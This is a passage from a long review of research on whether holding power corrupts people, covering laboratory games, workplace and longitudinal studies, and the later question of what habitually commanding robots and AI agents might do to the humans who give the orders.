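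Accountability can restrain powerholders who feel no responsibility. Guinote describes a 2015 experiment by Oc and colleagues in which participants repeatedly divided resources between themselves and others. Those with more power favoured themselves more, and they became more selfish when recipients gave compliant feedback. They divided the resources more fairly when the feedback was candid, although Tost notes that nothing required them to.

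The effect of compliance fits Kipnis's view that powerholders change because they are obeyed. It may also explain why abuse can be hard to stop, since people who depend on a boss have good reason not to be candid. But fairer behaviour under criticism does not show that the powerholder's character has improved. A leader who shares fairly because followers complain may go back to taking more once the complaints stop.

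### Leaders who could take real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in which leaders' decisions cost other people money (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*). In the first, they recruited 478 people at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader had one or three anonymous followers, who were in the same room but had no say in the leader's decisions.

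Leaders divided points that the researchers later exchanged for cash. They could accept a default division, give up a few points so that followers gained more, or take 50 extra points while their followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points while their followers lost 180 in total. These two selfish options left the group with less money. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose a selfish option.

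| Number of followers | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 59% |
| Three | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with the most power were twice as likely to be selfish as those with the least. The experiment avoids several weaknesses of the recall essay because the leaders had real control and nobody asked them to think about power.

This result does not show that power changed the leaders, though. The fourth option offered three times as much money, and someone who would not cheat a follower for 50 points might do it for 150. Having more followers also made selfishness less harmful to each of them, because three followers shared a loss of 60 points that a single follower would have borne alone. A person whose character had not changed might therefore behave worse in the more powerful role.

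The second experiment had 168 leaders. Before participants knew their roles, the researchers asked them what a responsible leader should do. About 97 per cent chose the default or the generous option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Leaders then made five decisions in each of three stages. All started with one follower and three options, but 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third.

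Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option, 47 per cent of those with low power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with only 19 per cent of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would be selfish in all five decisions rose from 20 per cent in the first stage to 25 per cent in the second and 39 per cent in the third. For low-power leaders it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent.

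Most of the increase came after the more profitable option appeared. The increase after leaders gained followers was smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). This suggests that temptation accounted for much of the overall increase.

### Did power amplify what the leaders were like?

Bendahan and colleagues had measured the leaders' personalities in advance, so they could test the amplifier view. They expected power to corrupt dishonest leaders more than honest ones. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty did not significantly affect how much more selfish leaders became as they gained power. The researchers also did not find that power had a stronger effect on leaders who had been more selfish in an earlier game.

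The testosterone results gave the amplifier view more support. Power increased the growth in selfish choices more than twice as much among high-testosterone leaders as among low-testosterone leaders (1.91 against 0.81). But it made the low-testosterone leaders more selfish too. Leaders' traits affected how much power changed them, but there was no sign that power made any group more generous.

Mead et al also expected power to affect people with high testosterone most. According to the University of Melbourne, they told each of the 206 participants that they had the best leadership score, then made half of them bosses and gave the other half equal control over the task. Being the boss increased the exploitative and entitled side of narcissism among people with high testosterone. If these people had felt no more entitled than others beforehand, power gave them a new attitude instead of amplifying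 an old one, so the amplifier view requires evidence that they already felt more entitled.

### Rescue or replacement?

These studies count against the claim that power corrupts everyone, but they do not establish that power makes good people better. The evidence for improvement comes mainly from priming and recall essays, which are among the weakest methods in the field. When leaders could take real money from other people, power made them more selfish on average, and honesty did not prevent this.

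The conditions therefore narrow Acton's claim. He wrote only that power "tends to corrupt", and the tendency seems strongest when selfishness brings a large gain, the harm to each person is small and nobody objects. A manager who takes a little from a large budget may meet all three conditions, but a nurse in charge of a ward, whose patients' families ask questions every day, probably does not.

The amplifier view also does little to explain the change that interested Kipnis most, the supervisors' lower opinion of their workers. The supervisors had never met these workers, so they had no existing opinion of them for power to amplify. Power could have brought out an earlier contempt for workers in general, though Kipnis's explanation does not require one. Power might both amplify people's selfishness or generosity with money and lower their opinion of the people they command.

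The amplifier view, like the theory that powerholders notice whatever serves their goals, is easy to apply after the fact. If an honest leader takes money, one can say greed was more active than honesty at the time. To test the view properly, researchers would have to name the relevant trait in advance and measure it weeks before giving anyone power. They would then randomly give some people control over a subordinate's pay and others equal control over the same task. Finally, everyone would divide the same sum with a stranger, so that the powerful had no more to gain than anyone else.

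The amplifier view would be in serious doubt if power made people with strong and weak moral identities more selfish by the same amount. The view also implies that powerful people differ from each other more than other people do, so finding equal variation in both groups would count against it too. Bendahan and colleagues' result on honesty already points against the view, but their experiment was small for testing whether two kinds of people respond differently to power. Detecting such a difference takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

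## Do minutes of power in a laboratory predict years of command?

In the experiments by Bendahan and colleagues, the leaders who took real money from their followers held power for a single session, while a head teacher may run the same school for fifteen years. We can infer little about the fifteenth year from even a reliable effect in the first hour, because the effect could grow or disappear in between.

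Suppose that becoming a manager immediately lowers someone's rating of their staff by half a point out of 10. If managers get used to their position and half of the remaining effect disappears each month, less than a hundredth of a point remains after six months. But if giving orders becomes a habit that lowers the rating by another hundredth of a point every week, the manager will rate the staff about 3 points lower after five years. An hour-long experiment would show the same half-point drop in both cases.

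Repeated dealings with the same people could also limit the effect. Someone who insults a stranger in a laboratory never has to see them again, whereas a manager who insults a deputy on Friday needs the deputy's help on Monday. Each of these possibilities should leave a different pattern in the data:

| What happens over time | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Effects accumulate through habit | Leaders differ more from similar non-leaders every year, and keep some of the change after stepping down |
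| Effects fade through adaptation | A gap appears soon after promotion and then closes |
| Repeated dealings hold effects back | Leaders treat strangers worse than before, but not the people they work with |

Schaerer, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing social power research within organizational behavior*, suggest that people may adapt to power. If so, one-off experiments overestimate its long-term effects. They also expect repeated dealings to restrain the powerful, because people who meet again can retaliate. Their main example is a 2015 study by San Martin and colleagues of groups split into a majority and a minority. Majority members paid more attention to the minority's objections when they expected to work together again, but minority members voiced more objections when they did not expect to. A lasting relationship may therefore make a boss more willing to listen but staff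 less willing to object.

If effects accumulate, laboratory studies could also make power look less harmful than it is. A change too small to detect in an hour could become large over ten years, so the failed replications described earlier do not show that holding power for years is safe.

Another problem is that participants in experiments have usually gained their power only minutes earlier, which makes it hard to separate the effect of having power from the effect of just having gained it. *Redefining power in social psychology*, an editorial from December 2025, describes a new questionnaire by Bartholomaeus and colleagues that measures the feeling of gaining or losing power, as distinct from the power a person generally has. If recall essays mainly produce a feeling of gaining power, their results may apply more to a manager's first week than to the following decade.

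### Moral reasoning after a few minutes in charge

Comparing managers at different ranks can't show whether power affects moral reasoning, so in *Does power corrupt the mind?* Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues ran an experiment. Using the game devised by Bendahan and colleagues, they randomly gave student leaders one or three followers, and three or four ways of dividing the points.

Before dividing the points, the 149 leaders in the analysis considered three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. Their score was the percentage of their choices that appealed to principles such as justice, rather than to self-interest, other people's approval or existing rules. The average was 39 percent, and leaders with three followers scored about 6 percentage points lower than leaders with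 one, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

These students had not yet made any decisions as leaders, so habit cannot explain the difference. They also probably had not lost any of their ability to reason about right and wrong, because the test comes from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people acquire principled reasoning over many years and do not normally lose it. A student who scored lower after reading about three followers could presumably reason as well as ever the next day. A manager spends forty hours a week in the role, and might reason less from principle for much of that time, or might stop noticing the role.

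The lower scores also had little to do with how the leaders behaved. About 51 per cent of leaders with four options took extra money at their followers' expense, compared with 25 per cent of those with three, but having more options did not lower their moral reasoning. Having more followers did lower it, yet made almost no difference to how many leaders took extra money (36 per cent with three followers and 39 per cent with one). Giurge and colleagues found some evidence that having more followers increased selfishness indirectly, by weakening moral reasoning, but this effect was no longer significant once they adjusted for age, gender and other differences.

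### Nobody is in charge all day

A head of department may give orders in the morning, take them from a director before lunch and have no say in decisions at home that evening. In *Power in everyday life* (2016), Pamela Smith and Wilhelm Hofmann studied these shifts using experience sampling, in which people answer short questionnaires repeatedly as they go about their lives. Times of San Diego (2016) reports that 210 people took part.

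Almost half of the participants reported being in a high-power position at some point. How powerful they felt depended more on the situation, such as their role at the time, than on lasting differences between people. Someone who has been a manager for ten years has therefore not felt powerful the whole time. If the feeling of power affects people, a laboratory session may imitate a single meeting fairly well, but the cumulative effect of a thousand such meetings is still unknown. If the position itself affects them, a session that produces only the feeling may miss most of the effect.

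Smith and Hofmann also found that low power had stronger effects than high power, which agrees with some of the experiments that included a neutral group. But their participants were not randomly assigned to situations. A failing project, for example, may make someone feel both miserable and powerless without either feeling causing the other.

Schaerer, Lee and colleagues describe a theory by Anicich and Hirsh that people who keep switching between commanding and obeying feel a conflict between the roles and become more cautious. If so, experiments that put people wholly in charge may be a poor guide to middle managers, who make up much of any large organisation, and even to chief executives, who answer to a board.

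### Ten days at work

Foulk, Lanaj and colleagues (2018), in *Heavy is the head that wears the crown*, took the experiment into the workplace. They surveyed 108 managers from a variety of industries (Foulk, *Being the boss is not always good*) on ten consecutive workdays. On half of the days the managers did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful, and on the other days a control exercise.

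On power days, the managers said they had been more abusive towards their co-workers and that others had been ruder to them. Their well-being was lower at the end of those days, and they found it harder to relax at home. The exercise had less effect on agreeable managers.

The researchers compared each manager with themselves on different days, in the same job with the same staff, so the results cannot be due to the kind of person who becomes a manager. But the managers reported their own behaviour, and doing a power exercise only on some days may have hinted at what the researchers expected. The exercise might also have changed what they counted as rude. Foulk suggests something like this happened with the rudeness they noticed in others, because people who feel powerful expect others to try harder to please them and take it as incivility when they don't.

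All 108 managers already had authority over others, so the exercise changed how powerful they felt, not how much power they had. If their reports are accurate, people who hold a position of power can still be affected by a surge in how powerful they feel. This counts against complete adaptation, but it doesn't show that the effects accumulate. That would require evidence that managers behaved worse on power days as the two weeks went on, or that they behaved worse on control days that followed a power day. Any such carry-over would also have made the measured effect too small by raising the level of abuse on control days.

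The bad evenings could make managers either less or more abusive later. A manager who notices that shouting at people spoils the evening has a reason to stop, but one who sleeps badly may shout more the next morning. The researchers assigned the exercise but not the abuse, so the evidence that the exercise caused the abuse is stronger than the evidence that the abuse caused the bad evenings. A quarrel with a colleague, for example, could have caused both the abuse and the bad evening.

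### What happens to people who become leaders?

National surveys that question the same people for years can show whether personality changes after promotion. In *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used one from the United States, with three rounds about ten years apart, and one from Australia, with rounds in 2005, 2009 and 2013. They selected people who supervised nobody in the first round but supervised others in the second and third. They matched these new leaders with people who never supervised anyone but had been similar at the start in age, gender, education, pay and personality. The samples included 90 new leaders and 161 other employees in the United States, and 431 and 818 in Australia.

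The new leaders became more conscientious than the other employees, by 0.37 standard deviations in the United States and 0.12 in Australia. In the Australian survey, the demands of the job seemed to explain the increase, which was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how much harder and faster people had to work. The leaders' emotional stability did not change significantly more than the other employees' in either country.

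Agreeableness is more relevant to Kipnis, because the surveys measured it by asking people how well words such as "sympathetic", "caring" or "kind" described them. It did not change significantly more among new leaders in either country. The Australian survey was large enough to detect a change of 0.12 standard deviations in conscientiousness, so it would probably have detected a substantially larger fall in agreeableness. This is some of the best evidence that years of supervising people do not make the typical supervisor much colder.

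However, it leaves open a narrower kind of change. A supervisor could stay warm with friends and neighbours but come to believe that the staff would do nothing without orders. Kipnis predicted that people in power would think less of their subordinates, but none of the survey questions were about subordinates. The survey also relied on the supervisors' descriptions of themselves.

*Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2022), a much larger German study, reports a different result for conscientiousness. It compared 2,683 leaders with 33,663 other people. Years before they took charge, future leaders were already more extraverted, conscientious, emotionally stable, trusting and willing to take risks than the comparison group. They became still more extraverted and willing to take risks as promotion approached. After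 promotion, they became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, but their self-esteem rose.

Conclusions about the effects of power depend on when measurement begins. Adlershof's *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren*, a German summary of the research, reports that the traits that had shifted before promotion later returned to their original levels. Suppose that a woman's willingness to take risks is 5 out of 10 five years before her promotion, 6 on the day she is promoted and 5 again five years later. Someone who started measuring that day would conclude that power had made her more cautious, although she had only returned to her earlier level. Perhaps ambitious people behave more boldly while competing for a post.

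The rise in self-esteem may take longer than one session to appear, since Kipnis predicted it but did not find it among his 28 students. It could equally come from higher pay, more respect or knowing that one has succeeded, none of which requires giving orders. The fall in risk-taking is harder to reconcile with approach/inhibition theory, which implies that power should make people bolder.

In *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes*, Nieß and Zacher (2015) followed employees in Australia for five years and linked another trait, openness, to moves into managerial and professional jobs, as both a cause and a result. Li and colleagues found no significant change in openness among new supervisors. The two studies did not examine quite the same change, though, because a professional job may carry no power over others. A senior engineer, for example, can work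 alone.

### Mayors who stay in office

Most personality research measures traits, but studies of public officials can use harder evidence of conduct, such as audits and contracts. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) examined audits of local government in Brazil, where mayors may serve only two terms in a row. Mayors who could still stand for re-election misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources than those who could not. Ferraz and Finan attribute the difference to accountability, because a mayor in the final term no longer has to please the voters. Second-term mayors had also been in office longer, so the difference might be mistaken for a corrupting effect of years in power.

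Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci (2017) came closer to isolating the effect of time in office. They compared Italian towns where the mayor had narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. Luck plays a large part in very close elections, so the two sets of mayors should have been similar. Where the mayor stayed on, public contracts attracted fewer bidders and cost more, and the same firms were more likely to win repeatedly.

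This is good evidence that long tenure can make government worse, but it doesn't show that the mayors had become worse people. Collusion requires trust between a mayor and a builder, which takes time to develop. A mayor who was willing to collude from the first day might need five years to find a builder to trust. Repeated dealings, which may protect a deputy from an abusive manager, can also help an official cheat the public.

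### Hubris syndrome

The best-known claim about what years of power do to people comes from David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson. In a 2009 study of American presidents and British prime ministers over the previous hundred years, they proposed that some had developed "hubris syndrome". They listed fourteen signs of the condition, including contempt for advice, excessive confidence in one's own judgement and a loss of contact with reality, and required at least three for a diagnosis. Owen and Davidson linked the syndrome to great success and to power held for years with few constraints, and thought that it usually faded once the person left office. Their cases included Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

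Hubris syndrome may be useful as a clinical description that helps colleagues recognise a leader who has stopped listening, but it is not an established psychiatric diagnosis and can't show that power was the cause. Owen and Davidson defined the syndrome as something people acquire in power, which partly explains why their cases appeared after the leaders took office. They did not compare these leaders with equally ambitious politicians who narrowly missed the top job, and who might have become just as sure of themselves with age.

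People also rarely become head of government without unusual confidence. A trait that looked like determination in a candidate can look like hubris in a prime minister, because the decisions are larger and more people are watching. Biographers usually know how those decisions turned out, so they may see a refusal to take advice as courage if a war went well and as a symptom of hubris if it went badly.

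### What else comes with years in charge?

Five things make it difficult to attribute a long-serving leader's behaviour to power.

The first problem is selection, which Sturm and Antonakis complain that much fieldwork cannot rule out. Employers select for traits they value. *Longitudinal effects of employees big five personality traits on internal promotions* followed 1,774 employees of a wholesale company and found that the 343 who won promotion tended to be more conscientious and less neurotic beforehand. This matters for corruption because *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did.

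Researchers can also get misleading results if they study only the people who keep their posts. Suppose that 30 out of 100 new managers become much colder, and that 20 of those 30 lose their posts within five years, along with 14 of the other 70. A survey of the 66 remaining managers will find that only 10, or 15 per cent, became much colder, which is about half the true rate. Li and colleagues counted only people who were still supervising others in the final round, which could have hidden a change of this kind. In a firm that rewards coldness, a survey of the remaining managers would overstate the change.

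Workload matters because busy people may be less considerate whether or not they have power. Schaerer, Lee and colleagues cite research in which demands on people's attention made them worse at taking someone else's perspective. A ward sister who forgets to ask about a nurse's sick child may be distracted by her other work.

Age is easier to account for. Anyone who has led for ten years is also ten years older, but researchers can compare them with non-leaders of the same age.

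Flattery is different because it is partly a consequence of power. A director whose staff laugh at every joke and hide every complaint may become conceited simply by believing what they hear. Anyone deciding whether to limit directors' terms should count this as an effect of power, but a test of Kipnis's theory should exclude it, because he claimed that controlling people changes the powerholder's opinions even without flattery.

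### A promotion lottery

A large employer could separate most of these explanations by randomly assigning suitable candidates to three groups. Many organisations have more suitable candidates than vacancies, and choosing among them at random would be no less fair than many interviews. The employer would offer the first group posts as team leaders, with control over pay and dismissal. The second group would become senior specialists with the same salary, prestige and workload, but no subordinates. The third would stay in their present jobs.

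Researchers would have to take their first measurements well before the vacancies were announced, because the German study found that people change as promotion approaches. They would repeat the measurements after a month, after six months and every year for at least five years. They would also follow everyone who resigned or lost the post, and analyse them in the group the lottery had assigned them to, so that differences between people who stay and people who leave would not be mistaken for effects of power.

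The study would need to measure how the leaders behave, not only ask them how kind they are. At each stage, everyone could mark identical pieces of work by people they had never met, as in Kipnis's experiment, and divide real money with a stranger. Colleagues from outside the team could also rate them. To measure the effect of flattery, the employer could give a randomly chosen half of the team leaders regular anonymous criticism from their staff.

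Comparing team leaders with specialists would show what effects command has beyond those of pay, prestige and hard work, and the yearly measurements would show whether those effects grow or fade. If the employer then rotated some leaders back into ordinary jobs, researchers could see whether any change lasted after they gave up power.

Such a study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the change in conscientiousness in Australia. About 390 in each group would be enough for a difference of 0.2. A civil service or a national chain of shops could run a study of either size, although its managers would have to accept that they had been promoted by chance.

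## Is control enough, or must someone suffer?

The promotion lottery would show what command does to people, but not which part of command is responsible for the effect. A team leader who can cut pay and dismiss people controls others and can also hurt them. The leader might come to think less of the staff because they obey, as Kipnis argued, or because it is easier to dock someone's pay after deciding that they deserve it. If obedience is the cause, even a boss who never harms anyone could change for the worse, whereas under the second explanation a boss who uses power kindly should not.

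To separate control from harm, it helps to ask who is on the receiving end. There are four possibilities:

- The target is real and suffers, like a prisoner whom a guard keeps awake all night.
- The target is real but unharmed, like a student who follows a leader's instructions for folding a paper aeroplane.
- The powerholder believes in a target who does not exist, like a worker whom the experimenter has invented.
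- The powerholder knows that the target is nobody, like a character in a computer game.

| The target | Study | Did participants control the target? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and suffers | Stanford prison experiment | Yes | Some guards became cruel |
| Real and suffers | Bendahan and colleagues | Yes | Leaders with more power took followers' money more often |
| Real and suffers | Van Kleef and colleagues | No | Listeners who felt powerful responded less to distress |
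| Real but unharmed | Paper aeroplanes, 1981 | Yes | More controlling leaders gave lower ratings |
| Real but unharmed | Festa | Yes, but not their pay | Autocratic leaders did not give lower ratings |
| Believed real | Strickland, 1958 | Yes | Supervisors trusted the closely watched worker less |
| Believed real | Kipnis, 1972 | Yes | Supervisors with powers gave lower ratings |
| Believed real | Overbeck and Park | Yes | Powerholders remembered more about the targets |
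| Known to be nobody | None of these studies | – | – |

"Suffers" here includes both prisoners who broke down and followers who lost a little money. The table leaves out experiments with recall essays, which give nobody control over anyone.

The one who obeys and the one who suffers can also be different. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants could earn a little money by ordering an agent to give another person a real, mildly painful electric shock. The agent was either a human or a robot that did not look human. When it was a robot, the participant had power over the victim, but only a machine obeyed the order. An experiment like this one could test both opinions of whoever obeys, the subject of Kipnis's theory, and feelings for whoever suffers, the subject of research on compassion.

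### What an invented worker can show

Strickland's supervisors came to distrust a worker who did not exist, and Kipnis's workers were probably invented too, so people with power can devalue a worker even when no real person suffers.

But the supervisors did not know that the workers were invented. A supervisor who cut a worker's pay believed that a real person had lost money, and could feel guilty or look for a reason the person deserved it. These experiments therefore cannot rule out explanations that depend on supervisors believing they had hurt someone.

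Studying rewards is one way to test these explanations. A supervisor who only gives raises neither harms workers nor imagines harming them. If such supervisors devalued their workers as much as supervisors who threatened dismissal, guilt could not be the reason. McFillen's finding that the kind of power made no systematic difference and Kruglanski's experiments on self-justification both count slightly against harm as the explanation. But McFillen did not vary how supervisors used their powers, and the supervisors in Kruglanski's experiments had to justify only watching a worker closely, which is a minor act.

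Festa's experiment, by contrast, gives some support to the idea that devaluation requires the ability to do harm. His autocratic leaders could not punish anyone, and they did not rate their subordinates' performance lower. But the experiment differed from Kipnis's in several other ways, so the lack of punishments may not explain the result.

The listeners in the compassion study by Van Kleef and colleagues controlled nobody, so the study cannot show that control dulls compassion, whether or not there is a victim. Researchers could not repeat it with a target known to feel nothing, because there would be no distress to respond to. They could only test whether people who have been commanding such a target respond less to the next person who is upset.

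### Has anyone tested power over nobody?

Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, tested aggression in something close to this situation. They primed some participants with power and measured how much they verbally abused a virtual robot. The priming did not make participants attribute less of a mind to the robot. In the main study, participants who had been thinking about power abused the less humanlike robot significantly less. One would expect the opposite if power by itself made people contemptuous of whatever they deal with.

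This is weak evidence because it relies on priming. Participants also differed in how much of a mind they attributed to the robot, and those who attributed less were generally more abusive.

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, modelled an experiment on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter told people to give someone electric shocks. With a robot as the victim, participants had fewer concerns than people have about abusing a person. Harshness towards a machine does not count as corruption in itself, because someone who shocks a robot without hesitating may be right that it feels nothing.

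Neither experiment had participants give orders, see them obeyed and then judge identical work. The experiments therefore did not test whether Kipnis's main predictions hold for a target that people know is not a person. Those predictions include that power holders take the credit for the target's performance, rate its worth lower and gain self-esteem.

### Power over others and control of one's own life

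Someone who commands nobody can still get their own way. This may be closer to personal control than to power over others, and surveys by Cislak and colleagues found that the two go with opposite behaviour. Kipnis suggested in 1972 that power does its damage because powerful people believe their own actions determine what happens, but if the surveys are right, that belief is harmless.

The first figure in each table cell is the unadjusted correlation with the antisocial outcome. The second is the link after adjusting for gender and the other kind of control.

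| Survey | Outcome | Power over others | Personal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793 adults in Poland | Verbal aggression | 0.18, then 0.28 | 0.01, then −0.20 |
| 445 employees in the United States | Readiness to exploit people | 0.09, then 0.14 | −0.06, then −0.11 |
| 557 employees in Poland | Both | 0.12 and 0.09, then 0.25 | −0.05 and −0.10, then −0.30 |

The links are stronger after adjustment because people who have one kind of control tend to have the other (the correlation in the first survey was 0.44), so the two opposing links partly hide each other in the unadjusted figures. Suppose two head teachers have the same authority over their staff, but one plans her own week and the other spends hers carrying out instructions from above. The adjusted figures imply that the second would tend to be more aggressive.

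The evidence for personal control is weaker than the evidence for power over others. In the first survey, personal control had almost no correlation with aggression before adjustment, and the link of −0.20 appeared only afterward. The statistical model also corrected for imprecise questionnaires, which usually makes links look stronger. Without that correction, the adjusted links calculated from the raw correlations are about 0.22 for power over others and −0.09 for personal control. In the second survey, the link with personal control fell just short of statistical significance.

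In the third survey, rank itself made little difference to how antisocial people were. Top managers reported twice as much power over others as ordinary employees did (5.3 against 2.7 out of 6), but they were only slightly more verbally aggressive (4.1 against 3.8 out of 7) and slightly more willing to exploit people (3.2 against 3.0), and neither difference was significant. Cislak and colleagues' explanation is that power over others and personal control offset each other. On their combined measure of antisocial tendency, a top post was associated with scores 0.42 points higher through power over others and 0.27 points lower through personal control.

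All of these figures come from people describing themselves at a single point in time. As the researchers acknowledge, aggressive people may feel that they have more power over others and less control of their own lives. The surveys also cannot show whether anybody suffered. Someone who agrees that they are "perfectly willing to profit at the expense of others" may never have done so.

If the distinction between personal control and power over others holds, it gives some reason to expect that giving orders to something that isn't a person is harmless, or even good for people, because it could add to their personal control without giving them power over anyone. But that depends on how giving the orders feels. Someone who enjoys being obeyed may react as if they had power over others, even if they know the target isn't a person.

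### Do people want power for its own sake?

Harm might also matter if power is attractive because it lets people hurt or help others. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2019) tested whether people would pay for power that brings them no benefit. Each of 288 students was paired with another player, and both would receive $12.30 by default. At prices of up to $2, the student could buy the right to set the other player's pay anywhere between $0 and $16.30.

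A student who paid might have cared only about the result, perhaps from generosity. To test this, the researchers later offered the same results as fixed choices. Suppose a student had paid $1 and given the other player $9, which left the student with $11.30. The student then chose between that outcome and $12.30 for each player. A student who wanted the other player to have $9 should give up the dollar again, so one who switched to $12.30 each had apparently paid for the chance to make the decision.

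Of the 178 students whose choices were consistent enough to classify, 27.5 per cent paid in the first part but never in the second. On average, they were willing to pay up to $1.08, about 9 per cent of what they could have kept. They gave the other player an average of $9.91, less than the $12.30 that player would have had without them. But the amounts varied widely from one round to the next, so these students seem to have cared more about making the decision than about how much the other player received.

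The researchers then changed what the money could buy. When students could lower the other player's pay but not raise it, 21 per cent still paid for power alone, though only 60 cents on average. When the recipient was a charity, 4 per cent did (two of 50). When paying meant a computer would pick the other player's pay at random, 2 per cent did (one of 47). Although these last two counts are small, both percentages are significantly below the main result.

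If the students had simply liked having more options, they should have paid in the charity version too, because it offered the same range of amounts. They seem to have wanted to decide directly for another person. But money given to a charity also helps real people, so the game doesn't test whether anyone would pay for control that they knew affected no one.

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, tested whether people still want power over a real person when it has no consequences. In this version, 193 students could spend up to $2 to change either a partner's earnings or the partner's points, which were worth nothing. The more they spent, the wider the range they could choose from. They spent an average of 60 cents on power over money and 59 cents on power over points, so power was almost as attractive when it could not help or hurt anyone.

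Twenty of the students only lowered their partner's earnings. Those who started with money bought much less power when only points were at stake, which suggests that they wanted to do damage. Those who started with points showed no such drop. Another 72 students sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their partner's earnings, and 55 only raised them.

Some students may have bought power over points just to have something to do, because anyone who spent nothing had no further decision to make in that round. Pikulina and Tergiman had guarded against this by making everyone type something, whether or not they paid.

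Both games measure the desire for power, not corruption. A student who pays a dollar to set a stranger's pay may have liked power before the experiment began. Pikulina and Tergiman also had students play the first part again at the end. Those who both times valued power for its own sake gave the other player about as much the second time ($10.04 on average) as the first ($9.41). The researchers found no evidence that power had corrupted these students, but noted that they may not have had it for long enough.

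### An experiment that could separate control from harm

To find out whether control is enough, researchers would have to vary control and its target separately. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, used a similar design. Each participant did a task with a person, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot, labelled as a subordinate, an equal or a supervisor. The same man played the human partner and spoke for both robots, using one script. But calling a partner a subordinate does not give the participant control over the partner's pay, and people may not believe that a humanlike robot can suffer.

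A more decisive experiment would give every participant the same work from one of three workers: a student who could lose real pay, a student who could lose only worthless points (as in Gidseg's game), or a simple program that the researchers truthfully describe as having no feelings. Half of the participants in each case would give the worker orders and could add to or cut its pay, points or score. The other half would see the same work but have no control over it. Everyone would then rate the work and the worker, and say who deserved the credit.

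The researchers could use real students as the workers. The students could record their responses to a few standard orders in advance and collect their pay afterwards, much as some of Gidseg's participants set the earnings of students in a later session. The program could then return those responses. This would avoid the doubts about invented workers that MacLellan ran into.

Suppose that controlling a student who can lose pay lowers the student's average rating by 1 point out of 10. The table shows how far the other workers' ratings should then fall if control is enough, if the powerholder must believe the worker is a person, or if the powerholder must believe the worker is a person who can be harmed.

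| Worker | Control is enough | Belief in a person is needed | Belief in harm is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who can lose pay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Student with worthless points | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program with no feelings | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure compares people with and without control over the same kind of worker, so it would not matter if people generally rated programs lower than students. The comparison would need a large sample, though. Suppose control lowers ratings of the student by half a standard deviation and doesn't change ratings of the program. The experiment would need about 126 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 750 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. If control lowered ratings of the student by only 0.3 standard deviations, it would need about 2,100.

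Kipnis's theory does not clearly predict that control is enough. He thought people look down on those who seem to have no will of their own, but nobody expects a simple program to have one, so its obedience may not lower anyone's opinion of it. Participants should therefore also judge work by a new student they have never commanded. If control changes how powerholders see people in general, participants who commanded the program should judge this student more harshly than those who only saw the program's work.

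Participants would also have to believe that the program was only a thing. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of robots being physically mistreated and found that moral consideration for a robot depended on how humanlike it was. A program with a name and a face might therefore seem like somebody, even if the researchers said it wasn't.

Using power may change what people believe about the target. One study in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) asked people to consider robots that were mentally and physically indistinguishable from humans. The researchers predicted that people would be less willing to accept that the robots could understand they were being harmed if dangerous work was killing them, but not if they were wearing out with time. If participants with control over a worker reasoned this way, their doubts about its suffering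 would result from using power, rather than being something that had protected them from its effects. Researchers should therefore ask participants what they think the worker can feel, both before giving them control and after they have used it.

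## What happens to people who habitually command AI?

Many people already give orders at work to something they do not regard as a person. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks surveys of US employees, reports that 16 per cent used AI daily in August 2026. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* describes the survey of 23,068 employees that produced the figures for a year earlier.

| How often employees use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
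|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |

Daily use was more common in technology (44 per cent), finance (29 per cent) and professional services (24 per cent) than in other industries (8 to 17 per cent).

Using AI does not always mean commanding it. Telling a chatbot to redraft a contract is giving an order, but asking it what a legal term means is much like using a dictionary. Most users also spend only a small part of the week on it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2 per cent of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, and that it took up 6.3 per cent of all working hours. If users and non-users work the same hours, that averages about five and a half hours of a user's 40-hour week.

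AI agents are more like subordinates, because they can carry out a whole task from one instruction. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. In a typical session, they give about four instructions, each of which sets off around ten actions, such as reading a file or editing code.

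Anthropic's own staff rely on agents even more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents' working hours outnumbered the employees' by six to one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes employees with no human subordinates who increasingly act as managers of several agents. Anthropic's staff are probably among the world's heaviest users, so they show what habitual command looks like but not how common it is. Even they have had such agents for only a year or two, which is too short to show what a decade of command would do.

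### What would the theories predict?

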